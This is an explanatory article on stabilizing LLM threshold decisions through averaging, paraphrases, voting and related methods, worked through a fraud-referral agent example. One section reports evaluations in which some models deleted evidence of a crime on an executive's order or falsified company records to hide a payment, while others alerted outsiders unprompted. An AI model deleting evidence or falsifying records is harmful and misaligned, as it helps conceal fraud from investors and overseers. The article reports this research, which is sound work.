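# Stabilizing AI Threshold Decisions: Averaging, Voting, Deliberation, Margins, Hysteresis and Human Review

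## Why the same case can fall on either side of a cutoff

In a threshold decision, a system compares a number with a fixed cutoff and acts only if the number reaches it. Smoke alarms and credit checks work this way, as do many systems that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots and AI agents. The model reads a case and produces a probability or a score, and the system acts if the probability reaches, say, 0.9 or the score reaches 7 out of 10.

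Two runs of an LLM on the same case often produce slightly different figures, and if the cutoff lies between them, one run leads to action and the other does not. This is a nuisance when sorting support tickets, but when the action is an accusation or a frozen account, it means that a person's treatment depends on which run was used. Engineers have six main remedies: averaging several estimates, taking a majority vote, letting the model deliberate for longer, requiring a margin above the cutoff, setting separate cutoffs for starting and stopping the action, and sending close cases to a human. How well each one works depends on the source and size of the variation.

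### The fraud-reporting agent

An AI agent might pay a company's invoices and reconcile its ledgers, with instructions to refer a matter for investigation whenever it puts the probability of fraud at 0.80 or more. It finds a supplier whose last five invoices all fall just below the sum that needs a second signature. On one run the agent estimates the probability of fraud at 0.83 and refers the matter, but on another run with the same files it estimates 0.78 and keeps paying.

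The *estimate* is the probability the model gives for one case on one run, here 0.83 and then 0.78. The *cutoff* is fixed at 0.80. The *centre* of a case is the average of the estimates the model would give over very many runs and wordings of the request. It cannot be observed directly, but averaging enough repetitions approximates it. *Noise* is variation between runs that should not matter. In this example, single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two thirds fall within 0.05 of the centre. *Bias* is error shared by all runs on a case. If the supplier is honest and the centre is 0.90, almost every run will lead to a wrong referral, and repeating the question will not correct the error.

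A standard deviation of 0.05 is within the range researchers have measured. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparison questions twice to several "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. One model gave identical probabilities both times. For the others, the average shift was between 0.007 and 0.039, and the largest single shift was 0.111. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average gap between two runs is 1.13 standard deviations, so these average shifts correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.006 to 0.035. Models that write out an answer may be noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied LLM judges, which grade or compare other models' answers, and found that repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, or 7% of the scale's length.

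### The chance that two runs disagree

Suppose that each run on a case leads to action with probability p, and that the runs are independent. Two runs can differ in two ways. The first acts and the second does not, with probability p(1 − p), or the first does not act and the second does, with probability (1 − p)p. The *flip rate*, the chance that two runs differ, is the sum:

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

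It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at one half when p is one half.

The value of p depends on how far the centre lies from the cutoff, counted in standard deviations. Take a case with a centre of 0.82. It lies 0.02 above the cutoff, or 0.4 standard deviations, and a bell curve has about 34% of its area more than 0.4 standard deviations below its middle. So the agent lets the matter pass on 34% of runs and refers it on 66%. The flip rate is 2 × 0.655 × 0.345, or about 45%, close to the worst possible. Now take a case with a centre of 0.95. The cutoff is three standard deviations away, a run falls below it about once in 740 times, and two runs disagree about once in 370. (Probabilities stop at 1, so the bell curve is only an approximation up there, but the lower tail is the one that counts.)

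| Centre of the case | Distance above the cutoff, in standard deviations | Runs that refer the matter | Runs that do not | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.82 | 0.4 | 66% | 34% | 45% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Cases below the cutoff flip as often as cases the same distance above it. With a centre of 0.78, the agent refers the matter on 34% of runs, and the flip rate is again 45%. A *near-cutoff case*, one whose centre lies within a few standard deviations of the cutoff, can flip often, while other cases hardly flip at all. The average flip rate over a whole caseload therefore depends as much on how many cases lie near the cutoff as on how noisy the model is.

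The fourth column of the table gives the *minority share*, the share of repeated runs that go against the majority. Some papers call this the flip rate, which can be confused with the larger figure for how often two runs differ. If 10% of runs go against the majority, two runs picked at random will differ 18% of the time.

### Where the noise comes from

The most familiar cause is random sampling. An LLM writes its output in small pieces called tokens, computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one at random. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. At 1 they are unchanged, and as the setting approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely token. After writing "0.8", an agent may draw a 1 or a 4 as the next digit. Larger differences can arise when an earlier draw leads the agent to focus on the suspicious invoice amounts in one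 run and the supplier's ten clean years in another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the effect of temperature on models' decisions to refuse or answer risky requests. Its stability index averaged 0.951 at temperature 0 and 0.896 at temperature 1.

The wording of the instructions can also change a decision. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the decision model Jev changed none of its decisions across 96 repeated requests, but it changed 4 of 48 when the grading instructions were paraphrased. Yagubyan put ten questions to two judges under two prompt templates with the same meaning, and the majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 comparisons, although one template also asked for step-by-step work, so slightly more than the phrasing changed. A company that runs its agent with one fixed prompt will never notice this kind of noise, because every run uses the same wording and its effect looks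 like bias until someone rephrases the instructions.

An agent's prompt also contains material besides the instructions, such as earlier e-mails, search results and text left over from previous tasks. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether irrelevant material can change a model's answer. Nine frontier models judged items from 14 tasks, which the researchers had filtered toward cases where a judge was likely to be uncertain. Over ten repeats of an identical prompt, verdicts changed at rates from 0% to 9%, depending on the task. Adding a different string of 64 random characters to the system prompt on each repeat raised the rate in 12 of the 14 tasks, to as much as 15%. Swapping the order of two opposing arguments changed between 0.3% and 11% of verdicts. The accounts agent's decision could similarly depend on whether the supplier's explanation comes before or after the invoices.

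The last source of variation is the hardware that runs the model. Data centres process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Because computers round each intermediate result, a different order can give a sum that differs in its last digits. This difference usually doesn't affect the output. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, the last digits determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring models' cultural values, describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. When the company used numerical routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

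### How much instability researchers have measured

A judge that picks the better of two answers is also making a threshold decision, with the cutoff at the point where the answers are equally good. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 such pairs 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority, and for each judge, 28% of the pairs had a minority share above 20%. The median minority share was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The minority share averaged 2.9% in 14 of the pairs and 23.6% in the other 15. Some gap was bound to appear because Yagubyan sorted the pairs by this same share, but the uneven spread is what we would expect, given the table above, from a mixture of clear cases and close ones.

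The paper calls this minority share the flip rate and concludes that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun. This understates how often two runs would differ. Leaving ties aside, applying the formula 2p(1 − p) to the average flip rates of the steady and unsteady groups gives a figure of up to about 21%, or one in five. On one question the flip rate reached 56%, which is possible only because the judges could also declare a tie, so the most common of the three verdicts took just 44% of the runs.

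Two features of the experiment raise its numbers. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the test has far more near-cutoff cases than an ordinary workload would. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between trials, so even a perfectly repeatable judge that always picked the first answer would split its votes about evenly. GPT-4o-mini leaned significantly toward the first position, so some of the 13.6% is position bias that the random ordering made look like noise.

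In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when runs always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance; 0.8 is the customary mark of good agreement. When the judges assessed whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the steadiest of the three, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. When three verdicts are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so the flip rate (the chance that two runs on the same case disagree) was at least 25.8%.

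Those figures show how often verdicts change but not which ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined both in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using Jev, a decision model that returns a probability with every verdict. They had Jev check students' chemistry answers against the individual points of a marking scheme, using a cutoff of 0.5, and repeated the full set of 819 checks five times. Depending on how they framed the question, 2.9% or 3.3% of the checks changed verdict at least once, and all of these had a mean probability within 0.1 of the cutoff. Most probabilities shifted a little between passes, but the shifts changed verdicts only near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80, one would expect the unstable cases to gather around 0.80 instead.

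The measured rates range from about 3% to well over a quarter, but they are estimates of different quantities. Jev's output has little noise, and many of its checks were clear-cut. The MT-Bench judges wrote text at ordinary settings about conversations that people also find hard to rank. Estimating how often a particular agent will change its decision on the same case requires measuring that agent's noise and counting the cases near its cutoff.

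### Why temperature 0 is no cure

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws that can cause flips, because the model then takes the most likely token at every step. Many developers assume that this makes its output repeatable. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested this assumption on aisev, the open-source code that Japan's AI Safety Institute uses to evaluate models. In aisev, one LLM grades another's answers as pass or fail. Tamba first found that the code never set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Items near the pass mark flipped between identical runs, with about 50% disagreement over 20 runs in the worst cases.

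Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. In 690 calls across two providers and three tiers of model, one or two of seven borderline items still flipped, even under a setting that permits only the most likely token. Because all seven items were borderline, this doesn't show how common such items are. Yagubyan's judges improved unevenly. The average minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, where one question still split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to the provider's servers, but if the answer order still varied randomly in those trials, position bias would also explain part of it. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) found that accuracy varied by up to 15% across runs at settings that should have given identical output,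 and tentatively attributes this to providers processing several customers' inputs together.

Full repeatability is possible on hardware the user controls. According to *GYROval*, the necessary settings reduce a server's throughput by about 33%, and hosted services do not guarantee repeatability. On some newer models, users can no longer set the temperature. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the setting, and Rao and Callison-Burch had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1.0 because its provider allows no other value. When they had Luna make 82 judgments twice, it returned the same verdict on 71.

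Even where temperature 0 stops the flips, there is a reason to avoid it. *GYROval* relays a warning by Miller that lowering the temperature can turn noise into bias. Suppose that the accounts agent, on a certain case, would write 0.78 on 55% of runs and 0.84 on the other 45%. The mean is about 0.81, above the cutoff, but at temperature 0 the agent writes 0.78 every time and never refers the matter. This also removes the only sign that the case was close, which was the flips. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that switching sampling off did not improve accuracy. Without sampling, their three judges scored 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2% on the faithfulness task, against 59.1%, 69.8% and 79.4% for an average single run with sampling. The differences are too small to show that switching sampling off does harm, but they don't support the idea that the most likely output is better.

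### When the decision is whether to report

The studies so far concern grading, where a flipped decision does little harm. A few experiments have repeatedly given models the same evidence of wrongdoing and recorded what they did. An early one was SnitchBench, which the developer Theo Browne built in May 2025 after Anthropic disclosed that Claude 4 might contact the authorities about misconduct. *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) reports that in the scenario that gave models access to e-mail and told them to act boldly, the model contacted the government 77.8% of the time. If every run had that chance, two runs would have different outcomes about 35% of the time.

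Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 models an identical prompt ten times each. The model monitors staff messages at a fictional trading firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to see the chief executive in the basement and then writes to a colleague for help, trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model to delete the employee's messages. The researchers read all 160 responses and sorted them by hand. The best category covered any attempt to alert colleagues or the police, although the model had no channel to the police and could only send messages within the firm. Several models behaved the same way on every run, and others did not:

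| Model | Raised the alarm | Only refused | Deleted evidence | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 42% |
| o3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 58% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The last column applies the reasoning behind 2p(1 − p) to three possible outcomes. Ten runs give only rough estimates of these rates. A model that raises the alarm in 3 of 10 runs could have a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Even so, given the same evidence, Grok 4 called for help in some runs and destroyed the record of a crime in others.

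A later study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found a similar spread in newer models. Each model acted as an assistant on the laptop of a startup founder who was winding up his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. The study ran the scenario 20 times per model and counted the runs in which the model falsified the company's records. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.5's rate of 65% gives a flip rate of about 45%, the same as for the fraud case with a centre of 0.82, although with 20 runs its true falsification rate could lie between 43% and 82%. The count covers only tampering, not whether a model reported the founder, but individual transcripts show that this varied too. GPT-5.5 altered the records in one run, refused to send investors a misleading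 figure in another, and warned the company's lawyer and the investors unprompted in a third. Some of the spread arises because a second model played the founder and improvised, so the runs were not word-for-word repeats.

The evidence was strong in both experiments, so doubt about whether a fraud had taken place can explain only part of the variation. Much of it seems to come from how the agent chooses between obeying, refusing and warning someone. A rule such as "refer the matter at 0.80 or more" is meant to settle that choice in advance, so that only noise in the estimate can change the decision. This works only if the agent applies the rule on every run. If an agent deletes evidence on half its runs, better estimates alone would not make its decisions consistent.

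## Averaging estimates over repeated samples and paraphrases

When a single estimate can land on either side of the cutoff, the simplest remedy is to collect several and average them. For the accounts agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write k versions of the fraud question that differ in wording but not in meaning.
2. Put each version to the model m times, each time in a fresh conversation, and ask only for a probability.
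3. Average the k × m estimates.
4. Compare the average with 0.80, once.

Five wordings with five samples each give 25 estimates for one decision. The model must write each estimate in a form that a program can read. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), for example, asks the model for brief reasoning and then a last line with a probability between 0 and 1.

The last two steps belong in ordinary code, because a model that does the comparison itself may not apply a cutoff of exactly 0.80. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests this by presenting the same decision as a probability cutoff, as a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. It infers from the models' choices which threshold they actually used, and cautions that a model's written decision need not follow from its stated probability and the stated rule.

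### Mean, median or log-odds

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. The median is the middle estimate when they are sorted. The log-odds mean converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a probability. A change from 0.98 to 0.99 shifts the log-odds much more than a change from 0.50 to 0.51, so estimates near 0 or 1 can have more influence on this mean than on the arithmetic mean.

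The median, mean and log-odds mean can lead to different decisions about a referral. If four runs give 0.78 and a fifth gives 0.999, the median is 0.78, the mean is 0.824 and the log-odds mean is 0.916. An agent using the median would leave the supplier alone, but one using either of the other two would refer the matter because of a single run. An estimate of exactly 1 causes a bigger problem because its log-odds are infinite. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows a convention under which the combined forecast is 1 whenever some forecast is 1 and none is 0. An agent with that rule would refer any matter on which a single run gave 1 and no run gave 0, so it is safer to cap the estimates at, say, 0.99.

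Failed runs have the opposite effect. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) averages five trials and counts a failed one as 0.5. If the other four are 0.95, the failed trial lowers the arithmetic mean by about 9 percentage points but the log-odds mean by only about 4, because 0.5 has log-odds of zero and is less extreme on that scale than 0.95. The median stays at 0.95.

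Theoretical arguments for the log-odds mean concern sources that each have some evidence of their own. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives an example in which this mean is exactly right. Two models each have evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, but both are overconfident and report 16 to 1. Averaging their log-odds gives 16 to 1, which is what the two pieces of evidence justify together. Repeated runs of one model on the same invoices have no separate evidence to combine, so these arguments don't cover them.

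The choice of averaging method often matters little in practice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question and compared the results by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142. All three did much better than a single forecast. For the accounts agent, with estimates around 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the log-odds mean is about 0.005 higher than the arithmetic mean, so switching to it has about the same effect as lowering the cutoff to 0.795. The median protects against stray runs but varies more than the mean when there are none. If the noise follows a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more estimates to be as steady as the mean. The calculations below use the arithmetic mean.

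### The variance of the average

Each estimate is the sum of the centre, a shift that comes from the wording, and an error that comes from sampling. Every sample of one wording has the same shift, while the sampling error is new each time. Averaging m samples of one wording therefore divides the sampling variance by m and leaves the wording variance whole. Averaging the results for k independently chosen wordings divides everything by k:

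variance of the average = wording variance/k + sampling variance/(km)

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer formula of the same kind, with further terms for the choice of model and other settings. The noise from each source shrinks only as the average includes more versions of that source. For instance, if document order affects the agent's estimate, the order has to vary between runs too.

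In the case with a centre of 0.82, two single runs disagree about 45% of the time. If we assume for now that all estimates are independent, the average of nine has a standard deviation of 0.05/3, or 0.017. The cutoff is then 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, and the flip rate falls to 20%. With 25 estimates, the standard deviation is 0.01, the cutoff is two standard deviations away, and the flip rate is 4%.

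Now split the variance of a single estimate, 0.0025, into 0.0016 from sampling and 0.0009 from wording. Two companies run the same model on the same supplier, and each has written its own version or versions of the question. The flip rate now compares one company's decision with the other's:

| Estimates that each company averages | Standard deviation of the average | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 45% |
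| 25 samples of one wording | 0.031 | 38% |
| 5 samples of each of 5 wordings | 0.016 | 18% |
| 1 sample of each of 25 wordings | 0.010 | 4% |

Twenty-five samples of one wording take 25 times as much compute as a single estimate and barely reduce the flip rate. Even an unlimited number of samples would leave it at about 38%, because the wording variance of 0.0009 would remain.

Using several wordings makes the decision depend less on which phrasing somebody happened to choose, but a company cannot see this benefit by comparing its own reruns. With one wording and 25 samples, two of its runs disagree only about 10% of the time, averaged over the wordings it might have picked. With five fixed wordings and five samples of each, they also disagree about 10% of the time.

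According to the formula, for a fixed number of calls, it is always better to use more wordings and fewer samples of each. It makes sense to stop at about five wordings because someone has to write the paraphrases and check that they keep the question's meaning.

### How much of the noise comes from wording

The split in the example is invented, and real ones vary widely. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured the split for judges that choose between two answers. They gave a Qwen model 40 items under 48 wordings, with the answers in both orders, and broke down the chance that two runs disagree by source. At temperature 1, repeated calls contributed 0.354 and wording 0.011. At temperature 0, repeated calls contributed only 0.006, while wording's contribution rose to 0.054.

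The likely reason is that temperature 0 always selects the most probable answer, even when it is only slightly more probable, so two wordings that slightly favor opposite answers always produce opposite verdicts. Repeated samples therefore add almost nothing at temperature 0, and paraphrases become the main source of variety.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each under two wordings, and also repeated identical prompts to measure how often each judge agreed with itself. Rewording lowered agreement below this baseline by 3 to 6 percentage points when the judge chose between two options, and by 18 points when it rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. A probability is a rating on an even finer scale, so rewording the fraud question could well shift the agent's estimates noticeably.

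A company can measure how much of its own variance comes from wording and how much from sampling by running a pilot with several wordings, and several samples of each, on a range of cases. The variance between the wordings' averages overstates the wording variance, because those averages still contain sampling error. With two samples per wording, the example above would give 0.0009 + 0.0016/2 = 0.0017, almost twice the true wording variance. Subtracting the sampling variance divided by m, the number of samples per wording, corrects for this. Feng and colleagues checked a correction of this kind by giving a judge identical prompts under different labels, so that the true wording effect was zero. The uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. On another set of items, the correction reversed which of two judges appeared more sensitive to wording.

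### The square-root law for a whole caseload

For the case centred at 0.82, averaging 25 independent estimates cuts flips by a factor of ten. The gain is smaller over a whole caseload, because averaging narrows the band around the cutoff in which cases flip, but cases inside the narrower band still flip often. A case centred exactly on 0.80 flips half the time however many estimates are averaged.

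Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, a study of what happens when a model grades many items in one prompt, work out the size of the effect. Suppose that scores across the caseload follow a bell curve, and so does the noise. Let D be the share of the total variance that is noise, and let h be the distance from the middle of the caseload to the cutoff, in standard deviations of the scores. When D is small,

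share of decisions that flip ≈ (√(2D)/π) × e^(−h²/2)

The share of decisions that flip on a rerun grows with the square root of the noise variance, because the width of the unstable band is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If the cutoff is at the median, where h is zero, noise that makes up 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, even though the model's scores can look almost perfectly repeatable. Noise that makes up 10% flips 14.4%.

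Averaging M independent estimates divides the noise variance by M, so it divides the flip rate only by about √M. If the flip rate is 14.4% with one estimate, averaging ten lowers it to 4.7% and averaging a hundred lowers it to 1.5%. Halving the flip rate takes about four times as many calls, which is a reason to take extra samples only when a case is close to the threshold.

The accounts agent's cutoff is far from the median, since most suppliers are honest. Suppose its estimates average 0.30 over all matters, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is then 4% of the variance, and the cutoff is two standard deviations above the mean. Just 1.2% of decisions flip, but because the agent refers only about 2.3% of matters, roughly a quarter of its referrals would not happen again on a second run. If it averages 25 independent estimates, that share falls to about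 6%.

### The Prompt Lottery study

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of averaging over paraphrases. The five researchers, from the freelancing company Upwork, took 33 pairings of a dataset with a type of grading task and ran each with five models and five prompts (an original and four paraphrases), for a total of 825 conditions. They set the temperature to practically zero so that differences would come from the wording.

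They measured agreement mainly with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Five runs of an unchanged prompt reached 0.89. Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80 (though their alpha was only 0.63). For models given reworded prompts, the paper reports 0.24 in its text but an average of 0.40 in its results table, both far below the human level. But an unchanged prompt scored just 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7, which is an ordinary setting, so if the higher figure is right, rewording the prompt lowers agreement about as much as sampling at that temperature.

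Agreement also varied by task, averaging 0.69 when judges checked whether a given text supported an answer and 0.28 when they scored an open-ended answer out of 10. The fraud question seems similar to the first task because it has a factual answer, but also to the second because nothing in the files settles it.

The researchers then compared four ways of combining the five verdicts, using three datasets with human scores. "Majority" takes the most common score and "average" takes the mean. "Plurality", in their usage, accepts a score only if more than half of the prompts agree on it and otherwise drops the case. The fourth rule does the same but falls back on the average instead of dropping anything. The table shows the correlation with human scores:

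| Dataset | Majority | Average | Plurality | Plurality, else average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that plurality works best. In tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of cases had no score that more than half of the prompts agreed on. Plurality leaves out the cases on which the judge was least sure, so its correlation would probably rise even if it didn't improve the verdicts on the rest. An agent that has to decide every case would also need a rule for the ones plurality leaves out. Among the three rules that keep every case, the plain average beats the majority on all three datasets and the fallback rule on two. On the third, the fallback rule is ahead, but both have the same 95% interval, 0.48 to 0.62. These results give little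 reason to prefer anything more elaborate than averaging.

To avoid making five calls for every case, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict, from the case and the prompt, whether the first verdict will match the consensus. If it predicts a match, the system stops after one call. Otherwise, it tries the other wordings. They report that this reduces the average number of calls per case from 5 to 1.99, or by 60%.

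That figure mistakenly assumes that 69.4% of all cases stop after one call, when 69.4% is the share of stable cases that the gate correctly recognises. In tasks with more than two scores, the first verdict matched the consensus in only 44% of cases. The gate would stop early on 69.4% of those and, by error, on 15% of the remaining 56%, or about 39% of all cases. With the paper's average of 4.25 calls for the others, the overall average would be about 3.0 calls per case, 40% fewer than without the gate. On yes/no tasks, where 95% of first verdicts matched, the average would stay near 2 if the gate were equally accurate there, but extra wordings help least on those tasks.

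The study also does not show whether the paraphrases themselves caused the improvement. It compared five prompts with one, not with five samples of a single prompt at a higher temperature, and Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging five times. Two other papers compared methods that used equal numbers of calls. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that twelve different prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts than twelve repeats of the best one. But those prompts told the model to look for different kinds of error, so they varied much more than paraphrases do. Feng and colleagues compared two wordings with the answers in both orders against four wordings with one order each, using four calls for each design. The accuracy of the two designs differed by at most 1.8 percentage points across ten settings.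 Paraphrases should still make decisions depend less on phrasing, as the variance formula implies, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy more than repeating one prompt does.

### Checking that the paraphrases ask the same question

The variance formula treats the shift in the estimate caused by each wording as noise around the correct value. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of the question, the shift it causes is an error that enters the average on every run.

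Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, describe a thorough way to check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. A language model writes the candidates, and a filter discards those that share 80% or more of their words with the original, since they would add no variety. A model then judges whether the two versions request exactly the same information, and a separate program tests whether each logically implies the other. Candidates must pass both tests. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the questions were the same in 92% to 98% of cases. Even with these paraphrases and no random sampling, up to 47% of questions received conflicting grades across wordings, depending on the model and the benchmark.

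Simpler checks that two prompts ask the same thing are weaker. The prompts in the Prompt Lottery study scored 0.93 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, yet agreement between their verdicts ranged from 0 to 0.7, and it was no higher for more similar prompts. Human raters gave the pairs an average of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, which leaves some room for real differences. In one pair, the original asks whether a response is "understandable" and the paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal paragraph could pass the first test and fail the second. Subasic and colleagues note that the longer phrase may raise the standard, so some of what they count as instability may be a sensible response to a different question.

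Gross errors in paraphrases can also go unnoticed. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template had reversed the meaning of yes and no, which inflated every judge's disagreement. They now check automatically that both wordings allow the same answers, point in the same direction and use the vocabulary of the same task. They acknowledge that two wordings can pass these checks and still set different standards. Messing found that one of five wordings for a multiple-choice test had left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall score when that wording was excluded, but would have accounted for 70% if it had been included and the cut-off replies marked wrong.

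A paraphrase can be accurate on its own but wrong in context. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options of a test question that asked for two terms used to describe weather. The option "wind direction and amount of erosion" became "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", which means the same but is no longer two terms.

Asking the accounts agent "How likely is it that these invoices deserve an investigation?" would bias its average upward, because invoices can deserve investigation without being fraudulent. If estimates centre on 0.78 for four sound wordings and 0.93 for this one, the average is 0.81, and with enough samples the agent will refer the supplier on nearly every run. Rerunning the agent would therefore not reveal the error. Comparing the wordings over a few hundred past cases would, because this wording would get higher answers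 almost every time, whereas ordinary wording noise raises some estimates and lowers others.

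## Majority voting over repeated decisions

A majority vote applies the cutoff to every run and then counts the results, whereas averaging applies the cutoff once, to the average of the estimates. If the accounts agent makes nine estimates for a supplier and six of them are 0.80 or more, the vote is six to three for a referral, so the agent refers the matter. An odd number of votes prevents ties. The agent can stop as soon as one side has five votes, since the rest cannot change the outcome.

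### The voting formula

Suppose again that the runs are independent and that each one leads to action with probability p. With an odd number of votes n, a majority needs at least (n + 1)/2 of them. The probability P that the vote leads to action is the sum of the chances of every count from there up to n:

P = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For three runs, the sum is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term covers all three runs leading to action, and the second covers the three ways that exactly two can. Two separate majority votes on the same case give different results with probability 2P(1 − P).

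In the case centred at 0.82, a single run leads to a referral with probability 0.655. A majority vote over three runs raises this to 0.726, and over nine runs to 0.837, so the flip rate falls from 45% to 40% and then to 27%. Voting makes the model's more common decision more likely, but the effect grows slowly with the number of votes when the two decisions are nearly balanced. At a centre of 0.82, it takes 27 votes for the majority to match the more common decision 95% of the time. At a centre of 0.806, where a single run leads to a referral with probability 0.55, it takes about 270.

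### Condorcet's theorem and self-consistency

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied how often a group reaches the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that he assumed each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the jury's chance of error shrinks toward zero as the jury grows.

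Removing flips requires only that the runs are independent and that p is not exactly one half, whether or not the usual decision is right. If an agent wrongly refers an honest supplier on 60% of single runs, taking the majority of nine runs lowers its flip rate from 48% to 39% but raises its rate of wrong referrals to 73%.

Voting over LLM outputs became popular after Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model reason through each question 40 times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They attributed the gain to correct lines of reasoning tending to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. The right answer can then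 win with well under half of the votes.

A yes/no decision loses this advantage, because every mistaken run gives the same wrong answer. The advantage may also be smaller for models that reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of competition maths problems. Voting did not become less useful overall, because with reasoning on, the models were usually wrong on far fewer problems.

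When a model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared single answers with majority votes over 64 answers on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. These are small models on very hard questions, so the proportions would differ for a strong model on routine invoices.

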